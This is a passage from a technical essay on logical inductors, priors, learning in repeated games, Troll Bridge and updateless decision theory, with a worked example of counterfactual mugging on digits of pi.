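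Suppose the construction targets a probability of 70% for a single undecidable sentence φ. It adds one more trader to the trading firm, at full weight and with no budget limit, which buys φ whenever the price is below 69 cents and sells it whenever the price is above 71 cents. Each of these trades makes a profit if a share of φ is valued at 70 cents. So the trader's average result, with weights of 0.7 for worlds where φ is true and 0.3 for worlds where φ is false, is never negative. The firm gains less than $1 in any plausible world and its other traders lose at most $2, so the new trader gains less than $3 in either kind of world.

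The new trader can't lose more than $7, because otherwise the average would be negative. Adding a trader with limited losses doesn't help any efficient trader exploit the market, so the prices still form a logical inductor. If the price settled below 69 cents, the new trader would buy shares every day and its average profit would grow past $3, which is impossible. By the same argument, the price can't settle above 71 cents, so it settles within a cent of the target.

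The target could have been any number strictly between 0 and 1. So some logical inductor settles permanently on a probability of 99.9% that PA is inconsistent, and it meets the logical induction criterion as fully as one that settles on 0.1%.

This freedom covers only finitely many sentences at a time. No inductor can come close to a distribution that is certain of all the true sentences of arithmetic, because every inductor gives zero limit probability to all of them being true together. If an inductor gave this a positive probability, then conditional on enough true sentences, the probability that all the others are true would exceed 2/3. Every true sentence would then have a conditional probability above 2/3, and every false one would have one below 1/3. A program that kept recalculating these probabilities from the inductor's prices would eventually settle on the right answer for each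 sentence. One could then write a formula of arithmetic that picks out the true sentences, which Tarski proved impossible.

A reasoner who can't decide between two logical inductors can't just average their prices. Suppose the nth sentence in a sequence says "on day n, the first inductor's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". The first inductor's price for it approaches 50 cents. Suppose also that no trader with enough time to calculate the first inductor's prices can exploit the second inductor. The second inductor's price then approaches $1 when the sentence is true and $0 when it is false, so the average approaches 75 cents or 25 cents. A trader can buy in the first case and sell in the second, making about 25 cents a share each time, so the averaged prices don't form a logical inductor.

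This example also shows that two inductors over the same axioms can differ by about 50 cents in their prices for the nth sentence on every sufficiently late day n, even though a calculation will later settle each of these sentences. Their disagreement about any one sentence ends, but there is always a new sentence they disagree about.

Averaging the limit beliefs generally fails too, because if two inductors have different limits, most weighted averages of those limits are not the limit of any inductor. Inductors are programs, so there are only countably many of them, but there are uncountably many weights between 0 and 1. The reasoner can still merge the two lists of traders to get a new inductor, but its limits are not guaranteed to lie between the original ones.

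### Choosing axioms and changing them

The deductive process also requires a choice of axioms. An inductor over PA converges to a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for "PA is consistent". If the process uses set theory instead, which proves that PA is consistent, the probability converges to 1 whatever the list of traders.

Someone who started from PA and later accepts a new axiom ψ can condition each day's prices on ψ instead of starting again, and the result is a logical inductor for PA plus ψ. The proof shows how a trader could copy any bet at the conditional prices by trading at the original ones. Suppose that "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and ψ costs 60 cents, so that φ costs 50 cents conditional on ψ. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells half a share of ψ, at no net cost. If ψ is false, it breaks even. If ψ is true, it gains 50 cents if φ is true and loses 50 cents if φ is false,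 just as if it had bought φ for 50 cents. Apart from some technical corrections, a trader that exploited the conditional prices could therefore exploit the original ones.

Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to infinitely many new axioms that a program can list efficiently, adding one each day. They show that, for any list of axioms that a program can produce and that is consistent with the original ones, a logical inductor's limit belief in the first n axioms together stays above some fixed positive number for every n. The extension could fail if this joint probability shrank to 0, as it would for the axioms of PA under the universal semimeasure. It would also shrink to 0 if each axiom independently had a probability of 50%, since ten of them would already have a joint probability of about 1 in 1,000.

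Conditioning makes the inductor's probabilities consistent with the new axioms, but the list still influences the probabilities of sentences those axioms don't settle. Suppose two reasoners with different lists both give ψ a limit probability of 0.5, but one gives "φ and ψ" 0.45 and the other gives it 0.05. After both accept ψ, the first gives φ a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The reasoners will go on disagreeing unless the new axioms settle φ.

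Conditioning does not protect against a false axiom. If PA is consistent, so is PA together with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", since PA can't prove its own consistency. A logical inductor conditioned on this axiom becomes certain that PA contains a contradiction, but for any given length, it also becomes confident that no contradiction of at most that length exists. The logical induction criterion does not rule out this inductor, because the inductor never violates its axioms.

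Dropping an axiom is harder than adding one. If she started from PA and now doubts one of its axioms, the price of the axiom's negation goes to 0, so conditioning on the negation means dividing by a number that approaches 0. The resulting prices satisfy the criterion, but only because no world remains plausible, so no trader counts as gaining anything.

Garrabrant's *Universal Inductors* (2016) leaves the axioms out of the starting point. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits, with no input from a deductive process. To use it for arithmetic, one lets each bit stand for a sentence, with 1 meaning true, and each day conditions on the sentences that PA has proved by then. The same inductor works for set theory if one conditions on the theorems of set theory instead. A reasoner who changes her mind about an axiom can go back to the unconditioned probabilities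 and condition on a different set of theorems, but the traders and their weights still influence the probability of every sentence that her axioms don't settle.

### The comparison with Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the source of the universal semimeasure, faces a similar objection. It favours short programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language. The usual reply is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. If a translator from one language to the other takes 1,000 bits, any program in the first language is at most 1,000 bits longer in the second. The probabilities that the two versions of the theory give to the same data therefore differ by a factor of at most 2^1,000, however much data comes in, and enough data outweighs any fixed factor.

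Logical inductors do at least as well as Solomonoff's theory in the limit. Suppose we add symbols to the language that the axioms don't constrain, and treat them as the bits of an unknown sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's limit belief in any finite string of bits is at least a fixed constant times the probability that the universal semimeasure gives it. They also prove that the reverse isn't true, so for any constant factor, the inductor gives some string a probability that exceeds the semimeasure's by more than that factor.

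But this doesn't show that two logical inductors are within a constant factor of each other. *Universal Inductors* poses this as an open question. The proof of the comparison with the universal semimeasure doesn't settle it, because the trader in that proof buys strings priced below estimates of the semimeasure that only ever rise, so it never finds out later that it overvalued a string. A trader that used another inductor's prices as its estimates could buy strings whose estimates later fell, and its dollar might run out before it reached the strings that really were underpriced.

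Even knowing the constant would be of limited help to someone who has to act. A factor of 2^1,000 disappears in the limit, but a reasoner whose prior favours the worse hypothesis by that factor may need 1,000 observations, each doubling the odds in favour of the better one, to reach even odds. If she has to decide after 50, the choice of language in effect determines her decision. For a logical inductor, the delay also depends on how soon proofs arrive. In the slow program example, the pattern trader could have quickly made the 99 bets it needed if a run had finished every day.

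Defenders of such methods can reasonably reply that nobody would choose a perverse list. Two people who listed short programs in two ordinary programming languages would both put simple strategies fairly near the top, such as buying claims of a kind that has always turned out true. Their inductors should soon agree on questions that proofs settle quickly and often, much as two sensible Solomonoff predictors do. This reply is weaker for long computations that finish only after the decision, and it fails for undecidable sentences, because no proof ever takes money from a trader that is wrong about them. It also relies on a judgement about which lists are sensible, which the criterion can't supply because it accepts every list that contains all the efficient traders.

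## What can be learned about other agents from a given starting point

If another agent runs a program that always halts, PA can prove what the agent would do in any given situation, even one that never arises, just as it can prove the value of a distant digit of pi. A reasoner with the program's text and enough time can run it on any situation, and then her starting point no longer matters.

An agent rarely has both the text of another agent's program and enough time to run it before she must act. The program may also work by predicting her, so that she would have to simulate an agent that is simulating her. In these cases she has to watch the other agent and generalise. She can then learn how it behaves in the situations that arise, but not how it would have responded to things she never does, and her decisions often depend on those responses.

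### An offer that she never makes

Suppose that she can make an offer to another agent, the responder. She gains 5 if the responder accepts, loses 2 if it refuses, and gets 0 if she makes no offer. If she gives acceptance a probability of 0.2, she expects

0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6,

so she makes no offer. If the same choice comes up every day, she never sees a response and has no reason to move from 0.2, even if the responder's program would accept every offer. Another reasoner, who starts at 0.3, expects 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 2 = +0.1. She makes the offer on the first day and sees what happens. The dividing line is 2/7, or about 0.286. Two reasoners on either side of it can have almost the same beliefs on the first day and very different ones a year later, although neither has made a mistake.

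Logical inductors have the same problem. A bet at an inductor's conditional prices breaks even when the condition is false. So if the inductor gives acceptance a probability of 0.2 conditional on her making an offer, and she never makes one, no trader ever profits by correcting the 0.2. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Garrabrant with pointing out that agents who simply maximise expected utility using an inductor's probabilities fail for this kind of reason.

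### What a patient reasoner gains by trying

A patient reasoner should also count what she would gain later from knowing the answer. Suppose that the responder's program gives the same answer every time and that N days remain. One offer reveals the answer, after which she either repeats the offer every day or stops. She expects

0.2 × 5N − 0.8 × 2 = N − 1.6,

so a trial is worthwhile with only two days to go. If she starts at 1%, she needs 40 days, and at one in a million she needs about 400,000. Any positive probability is enough if she is patient enough. But if each day matters to her only 90% as much as the day before, her whole future counts for ten days, and at 1% she never finds out.

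This assumes that the responder always gives the same answer. A program whose answer depends on the full history has a separate answer for each possible history. She lives through only one history, so she never sees most of those answers, however many offers she makes.

Patience stops helping if she expects punishment for trying. Suppose she believes that a responder who refuses will also retaliate, costing her 2 on every later day. She then expects

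0.2 × 5N − 0.8 × 2N = −0.6N,

which gets worse the longer she looks ahead. She never makes the offer, and she never learns whether the retaliation would have come. A threat in bargaining can work for the same reason. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use an extreme version of such beliefs. A dogmatic prior gives a very high probability to getting no reward ever again after any departure from one particular policy. A Bayesian agent with this prior keeps to the policy unless its prospects there are already very poor.

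### Requiring the trials

Oesterheld and colleagues instead require the agent to experiment. In their theory, an agent faces one decision after another and considers a list of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent estimates the reward it will get. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep trying what the hypothesis recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these trials fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

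Their algorithm runs an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which in their example is 1/(n × i²) in round n for the hypothesis in place i on the list.

The offer fits this scheme if the payoffs are rescaled to 0 for a refusal, 2/7 for no offer and 1 for an acceptance. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends making no offer and promises 2/7, and the second recommends making the offer and promises 1. The agent tries the offer in the second round. If the responder accepts, the second hypothesis earns more than it paid and soon wins every auction. If the responder always refuses, each trial costs that hypothesis at least 2/7, and its allowance pays for only about a dozen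 trials in the first million rounds. The agent therefore learns how the responder reacts and loses little by trying.

The agent eventually experiments whatever its starting probabilities, but a low place on the list can delay the experiment beyond any practical horizon. If "make the offer" is in place 100 instead, its allowance is so small that it can't outbid the first hypothesis until more than 10^1,200 rounds have passed.

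Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately leave the rewards of untaken options undefined in their theory. To show why, they describe a choice between a sure 1/2 and an option whose reward is 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 1/2 on this problem, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, though after taking the sure 1/2 it might think it missed out on 1. An agent that satisfies their criterion learns to take the sure 1/2 almost always, because it judges options only by the rewards it has received.

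Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a lone defector gets 1 while the other player gets 0. If both agents try defecting only in the same, increasingly rare rounds, every trial yields 0.2. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a payoff above 0.6 then keeps failing its trials, and cooperation lasts. Neither agent ever sees what it would get by defecting alone. If one agent regularly found the other cooperating during its trials, that agent would have to start trusting the hypothesis, and cooperation would break down.

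Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents of this kind can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. The outcome therefore depends a great deal on details of the agents that the criterion doesn't specify. The criterion also counts only the current round's reward, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a trial that would bring retaliation later.

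### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent whose own reasoning keeps it from crossing a bridge that is safe to cross. The agent gets +10 if it crosses safely and 0 if it stays away. If it crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The agent searches for proofs in PA about the payoff of each act and takes the act with the highest proved payoff.

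Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA proves S itself. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves S and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent can prove that staying away gives 0. It would cross only if it had also found a proof that crossing gives 0 or +10.
3. The agent's crossing is the result of a finite computation, so PA proves that it crosses. PA then proves that the agent gets −10 and also that it gets something else, which makes PA inconsistent.
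4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent does get −10.

All this reasoning can take place within PA, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent finds the proof and stays away. If PA is consistent, the troll would never have blown up the bridge, and S is true only because the agent never crosses.

This may be excusable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. A commenter on the essay gave a sane-sounding version of the agent's reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is good, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski replied that one shouldn't judge an act by first assuming that only a mad agent would choose it. A chess player, for example, has to work out where a move leads before deciding that it is mad.

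Demski's reply is more convincing for an agent that uses probabilities. Suppose the agent is certain of whatever PA proves and takes the act with the higher expected payoff, staying away in a tie. The expected payoff given an act is undefined if the act has probability 0, so the agent also has a rule to immediately take any act to which it gives probability 0. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If PA proves S, crossing has an expected payoff of −10 or a probability of 0, so the agent could cross only because of the rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again gives a proof of S.

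The agent is therefore certain that crossing would cause the explosion, whatever probability it gives to the rule ever applying. It refuses to cross even if the explosion would lose it only 0.000001 utility and a safe crossing would gain it 10, although an agent that weighs risks should clearly cross in that case.

A slightly higher starting probability would have solved the problem in the offer example, but it doesn't here, because every agent of this design that respects the proofs reaches the same conclusion. An agent that learns from rewards without doing any logic can do better. Demski points out that it will cross every time if it starts with a high enough expectation of success.

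Experience doesn't help the logical agent either. In a repeated version, the agent sometimes crosses at random to gather evidence, and the troll blows up the bridge then too. An agent that chooses by a logical inductor's prices may cross successfully for a long time, getting +10 each time. According to Demski, who leaves out the proof, it eventually notices the Löbian argument and stops. After that it crosses only at random and the bridge explodes every time, so all its new evidence supports its mistaken refusal to cross.

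Demski acknowledges a limit to this sequence of ideas. The rule for probability-0 acts is meant to prevent a different mistake, in which an agent rejects an act simply because it can prove it won't take it. Dropping the rule would bring back that more common mistake, so the example mainly shows that logical agents still lack a good account of what would happen if they acted differently.

### A grain of truth

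Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who repeat a game with each other forever, know their own payoffs, and start with beliefs about each other's strategies. They prove that if these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, Bayesian updating leads the players to predict future play accurately, and play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Beliefs are compatible if, for example, each player gives the others' actual strategies a positive probability, known as a grain of truth.

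A player can learn to predict an opponent even if her prior gives the opponent's true strategy little weight. Suppose that strategy involves no randomness and starts with a weight of 1/1,000. Whenever the player gives a probability of at most one half to the move she then sees, the weight of the true strategy at least doubles, because that strategy predicted the move with certainty. The weight can't exceed 1, so this happens at most nine times.

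Kalai and Lehrer's result concerns only what happens in the game, not what would have happened if the players had moved differently. Suppose that the reply to an offer comes one round later, so that the players see all of each other's moves. A player who is sceptical and impatient enough never makes the offer, even though the responder would always accept and she gives this some probability. She correctly predicts that nothing will happen. The play is the same as in an equilibrium where the responder would refuse every offer, so it fits the result, but she misses a gain of 5 in every round.

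In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. Each expects the other to cooperate until some round t, or forever, and to defect for good once either player has defected. Whatever weights a player gives to the values of t, her best reply is a strategy of the same type, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever, depending on how soon each expects the other to defect. If the players also consider the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

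The economist John Nachbar argued from 1997 on that rich lists generally fail in this way. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player, the matcher, wins if the coins agree. Suppose the matcher learns to predict every strategy on a list and plays to match it, without randomising. If her opponent uses her own strategy with heads and tails swapped, the two coins always differ. She would match this strategy if she could predict it, so it can't be on the list. Yet it differs from her own strategy only by the swap. The program Contrary defeated the separator in the same way.

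### Players who consult the same oracle

Leike and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. When asked whether a program prints 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. If a program has some chance of never printing anything, the oracle can divide that probability between 0 and 1 in any proportion.

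A program can ask an oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong, so the oracle must answer with a fair coin flip. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, which is consistent with the answer.

Players can use the oracle to choose moves. If a player values one move at 0.7 and another at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, she can write a program that prints 1 with probability 1/2 + (0.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.6. She asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and when it answers yes, she takes the better move. If the moves are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. Her strategy is therefore a program that consults the oracle. The class of all such strategies contains every computable strategy and the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategy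 in the class they face.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) state and prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which they say the 2016 paper had not fully done. In matching pennies, their Bayesian players come close to an equilibrium, and when both care little about later rounds, each shows heads about half the time.

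Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the oracle's class of strategies. The theorem assumes that each randomising strategy in a class has a non-randomising stand-in, which only makes moves that the original makes with at least some fixed probability. One strategy in the oracle's class uses the oracle in round t to find which move the t-th program on a list of all programs would make, and then makes the other move. Every non-randomising strategy is on that list, so it differs from this strategy in some round and can't be its stand-in.

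Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another objection in 2001. If small random amounts perturb the payoffs, two moves almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players never randomise, and in matching pennies they can't be rational and also predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players' payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the values exactly equal. This answers the objection in their setting, but the equilibrium then depends on a very delicate balance, which the oracle has to arrange.

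Some reflective oracles can be approximated by a program whose answers converge, but, as with an inductor's limit beliefs, nobody can tell how close the answers are at a given time. Different oracles can treat the same program differently if it never prints anything, so the choice of oracle is part of a reasoner's starting point. All the players must use the same oracle, a requirement that Wyeth and colleagues say is hard to justify. The requirement is easier to accept for an agent predicting its own later choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops this use for agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they are predicting.

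### When the players don't know the game

If the players also have to learn the rules and payoffs, a grain of truth no longer ensures that they reach an equilibrium. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the matcher in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails while her opponent always plays heads, so she wins two thirds of the rounds. She could win every round by always playing heads, and her opponent could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But under some dogmatic priors both go on like this forever, because each is nearly sure that any change would mean never winning again. Both priors give the true situation a positive probability, but neither player ever does anything that would reveal it.

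Thompson sampling avoids this. An agent that uses it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues show that if all players in any computable game do this over the oracle's class, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1. The agents typically still don't learn how the others would respond in situations that never come up.

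The guarantee is also relative only to the best an agent could do from its present position. An agent still satisfies it after trying something and provoking permanent retaliation, as long as it then does the best it can. So the guarantee doesn't show that the reasoner who feared retaliation should have made her offer.

The equilibrium that agents reach may be a bad one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two agents using Thompson sampling may not end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. Which outcome they reach depends on their priors and their random draws.

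## Updatelessness, first for coin tosses and then for digits of pi

Other agents can also predict the reasoner, and some may reward her for what she would have done in a situation that never arises. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes such a case. A predictor who is always honest tells you that he tossed a fair coin and it came up tails. He asks you for $100. He adds that if the coin had come up heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet him again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

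Someone who would pay has, before the toss, an even chance of gaining $10,000 and an even chance of losing $100. She expects

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

Someone who would refuse gets nothing either way. After tails, though, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. If she had heard of the game beforehand, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused, which would have made paying cheaper. Nesov rules this out by letting her hear of the game only after the toss.

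The predictor in counterfactual mugging doesn't have to be superhuman. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents a card game as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice thinks, states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws Low, showing the card cuts her loss to zero. But if she always shows a Low card, Bob knows that a hidden card is High, so she loses $1 on every High card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. To get the lower average loss, she must hide a Low card even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

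### The updateless rule

Wei Dai proposed a rule for such cases in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asked readers to put themselves in the place of a decision algorithm that knows its own source code and receives one input, made up of all its memories and observations. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out a later version of the rule. For each policy f, the agent calculates

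EU(f) = the sum over all histories E of M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the weight that the original prior gives to history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how good E is. The agent picks the policy with the highest total. When an input arrives, it looks up what that policy prescribes and does it. The input plays no part in the calculation, so an agent that remembers its policy never has to calculate expected utilities again.

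In Nesov's problem, the policy of paying scores $4,950 and the policy of refusing scores $0, so the agent pays on tails. If it compared the same policies after conditioning on tails, paying would score −$100 and it would refuse. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that, to act as you would ideally have precommitted to act, you have to both choose a decision rule instead of a single act and stop conditioning on what you have observed.

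An updateless agent still makes use of its observations, because its policy can prescribe a different act for each of them. Its observations just don't change the weights in the sum. A comment on Nesov's essay shows why this matters by adding a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. Suppose the original prior gives probability r to meeting the second predictor and 1 − r to meeting the first. Paying is then best if

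(1 − r) × 4,950 > r × 10,000,

which holds when r is below about 0.33. An agent that started with r = 0.4 refuses the first predictor even while standing in front of him, when it knows that it has not met the second.

A fair coin also hides the problem of deciding which prior counts as the original one, because everybody gives heads a probability of one half until the coin lands. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) replaces the coin with an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble, and makes the payment and the reward equal. Paying when the marble is blue is then worthwhile only if red had a probability above one half. If you have studied the urn for years, and your probability for red was 0.4 in some years and 0.6 in others, the rule gives opposite answers depending on the year and doesn't specify which answer is right.

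### Whether to pay for a coin that has landed

The main argument for paying is that anyone who cared about her average winnings and heard of the game before the toss would want to bind herself to pay, and would pay up to $4,950 for a contract that did so. According to the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, rival theories recommend agreeing beforehand but refusing when the time comes. An agent that follows one of them therefore has an incentive to modify itself, which the entry describes as risky. An updateless agent doesn't need to, because it already does what it would have bound itself to do.

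A symmetrical version of the game makes refusing look worse. The predictor asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead however the coin lands, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. This is a good reason to care about what you would have done, at least in this game, but it doesn't settle Nesov's original problem, in which the payer is $100 poorer after tails.

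The case for refusing starts with a person who knows that the coin has landed and that no act can bring back the $10,000. She can agree that binding herself would have been wise and point out that she didn't do it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues more generally that binding turns your later self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of making a decision. If so, the fact that binding yourself is wise does not show what an unbound person should choose.

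She can also refuse and still be consistent over time. A sophisticated chooser, as philosophers call her, predicts her own later choices and makes only plans she will carry out. She foresees that she would refuse, so she never plans to pay. She would still buy the contract if someone offered it, which shows she would rather be a different kind of chooser.

According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, intuitions shift with the framing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of this family of decision theories, has argued that most people would pay if the predictor were a regular feature of their lives. But an ordinary, updating agent would also have a reason to pay a predictor it met regularly, since it could expect rewards on later tosses. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also recommends paying, but explains it by something like a wish to cooperate with one's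 past self. This claim seems more modest. Self-binding shows what sort of agent, before the toss, one would want to be, but a person who has already seen tails needs some further reason to act like that agent.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

A logical counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), the predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, he would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid the $100 if it were even.

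The predictor's job is harder with a digit of pi than with a coin. To find out what an agent would have done on tails, he can run its program with "tails" as the input. But if the digit is odd and the agent calculates it for itself, no run of the unmodified program will show the agent finding an even digit. In Nesov's solution, the predictor finds the step that checks whether the digit is even, replaces the result with "yes", and runs the rest of the program to see whether the agent pays.

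A commenter on the essay asks how the surgery would work on the fact that 1 is odd, and concludes that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, so the result depends on the details of the predictor's program. Nesov replies that such pervasive facts are harder to change but not different in kind. Even for a digit of pi, the surgery can give odd results. Suppose one agent calculates the digit once and another calculates it by two methods and compares the results. If the predictor alters only one calculation, the second agent finds a mismatch and may do something it would never do in reality. The two agents may therefore receive different payments even if they always act alike in reality.

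Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes a case with higher stakes. You care only about the number of paperclips. The predictor tells you that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and you check the calculation. Because it is odd, you control a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If it had been even, an agent that cares only about staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple agent asks you to hand over control. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have agreed to swap control whether it was odd or even, because the swap gave you an even chance of 10^20 paperclips instead of an even chance of 10^10.

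Dai adds an everyday version in which two people building an AI together can either fix the relative weight of their goals now or let the AI set it later, when it knows more, using a bargaining formula. He doesn't say which is right. One commenter first advised keeping the whole universe, since both parties know the digit. Dai asked whether the commenter would have taken an earlier chance to become an agent that gives it up. After several changes of mind, the commenter admitted to being confused.

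### Writing a program that will know the answer

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) turns Dai's question into an argument. An AI that can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a second program, which will face the logical counterfactual mugging with plenty of computing power. The program's winnings and losses go to the AI. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half should accept, so it writes a program that pays.

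If the AI would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit, it would write programs that decide differently from itself. The essay concludes that an AI can avoid this only by keeping an unchanging logical prior, and that it must pay even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It calls this conclusion "pretty startling" and asks whether there is a way out. A comment in the discussion distinguishes the question of what kind of AI to write from the question of which decision theory to follow oneself. The argument is strong on the first question but again faces Schwarz's point about automata on the second.

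The updateless agent in this argument can still do mathematics. The goal in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) is an agent that pays in the mugging but calculates the digit when offered an ordinary bet. If an ordinary bet wins or loses $1 at even odds, picking a side blindly has an expected gain of 0, while calculating the digit and backing the right side gains $1 whichever way the digit comes out. Calculating is therefore the better policy under the original prior. How an agent could work out the best policy without first doing all the mathematics is a separate problem.

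### A forecast made before anyone can calculate the digit

A different version of the game doesn't need surgery. Suppose everyone can carry out 10^5 steps of computation now, too few to learn anything about the parity of the 10^10th digit of pi, and 10^100 steps later, enough to calculate it. While nobody knows the digit, the predictor writes down p, its probability that the agent will pay later, given that the digit is odd. Later, if the digit is even, the predictor pays the agent $10 with probability p. If the digit is odd, the agent may pay the predictor $1.

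While the predictor is forming its forecast, it still assigns a probability of about one half to "the digit is odd," so it can condition on that statement in the ordinary way, without having to imagine the agent making a false calculation. A logical inductor could do this with its conditional prices.

Suppose that the agent's policy is to pay with probability q, that the predictor's forecast matches it, and that the original prior gives "even" a probability of e. The policy's expected gain in dollars is

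e × 10q − (1 − e) × q = (11e − 1) × q.

The best policy is to always pay if e is above 1/11 and never pay if it is below. At even odds, an agent that always pays expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50. More generally, paying is best when e is above C/(R + C), where R is the reward and C is the payment. With Nesov's $10,000 and $100, the threshold is 1/101.

Even if the agent later proves that the digit is odd, the formula still uses the original probability e = 1/2. Paying still scores $4.50, so the updateless agent hands over the dollar.

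Logical updatelessness makes the starting point matter more, because a proof no longer cancels the effect of an agent's first opinion about a digit of pi. Suppose one updateless agent starts at 50% for "even" and another starts at 5%. The second expects 0.05 × $10 − 0.95 × $1 = −$0.45 from a policy of paying, so its policy is to refuse. After both prove that the digit is odd, the first pays and the second doesn't, even if they agree about everything else in arithmetic. No further proof will change this as long as each keeps to its policy.

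The sum also depends on the forecast following the policy. If the predictor would write down p = 0.9 for any agent at all, the agent gets the same expected reward from an even digit whatever its policy is, and it should keep its dollar when the digit is odd. At even odds, paying is worthwhile only if being a payer raises p by more than 0.1, because

0.5 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.5 × 1.

The predictor must therefore know something about this particular agent. It might have read the agent's program, or watched it play earlier games about other digits, since about half of those digits would have been odd.

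### Giving weight to impossible mathematics

A coin that lands tails could have landed heads, but a digit of pi has only one possible parity. Once the agent has proved that the digit is odd, it would get the $10 reward only in a case that contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, and paying for a good result there seems strange.

One comment on Dai's problem objects that an agent learns from an observation where it is among several possible worlds, all of which count, but learns from a calculation which worlds exist. The other logical case therefore "doesn't exist and has zero value". On this view, the agent should pay when the problem uses a coin toss and refuse when it uses a digit of pi.

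Defenders of paying can answer that the weight of one half reflected what the agent could tell at the time, which is all that Hacking's notion of possibility requires, and never meant that both parities were possible. The figure was also sensible. If the agent played the game with 1,000 different digits, about half of them even, a payer would make about 500 × $10 − 500 × $1 = $4,500 and a refuser would make nothing, and this calculation involves no impossible worlds. A participant in the discussion of Dai's problem made this point by noting that about half of all logical coins fall heads. The reply was that this changes the subject, because an agent that pays for this reason is coordinating across many games, whereas the problem concerns one game whose digit is known. The reply is fair, but it is an equally good objection to paying after a single coin toss.

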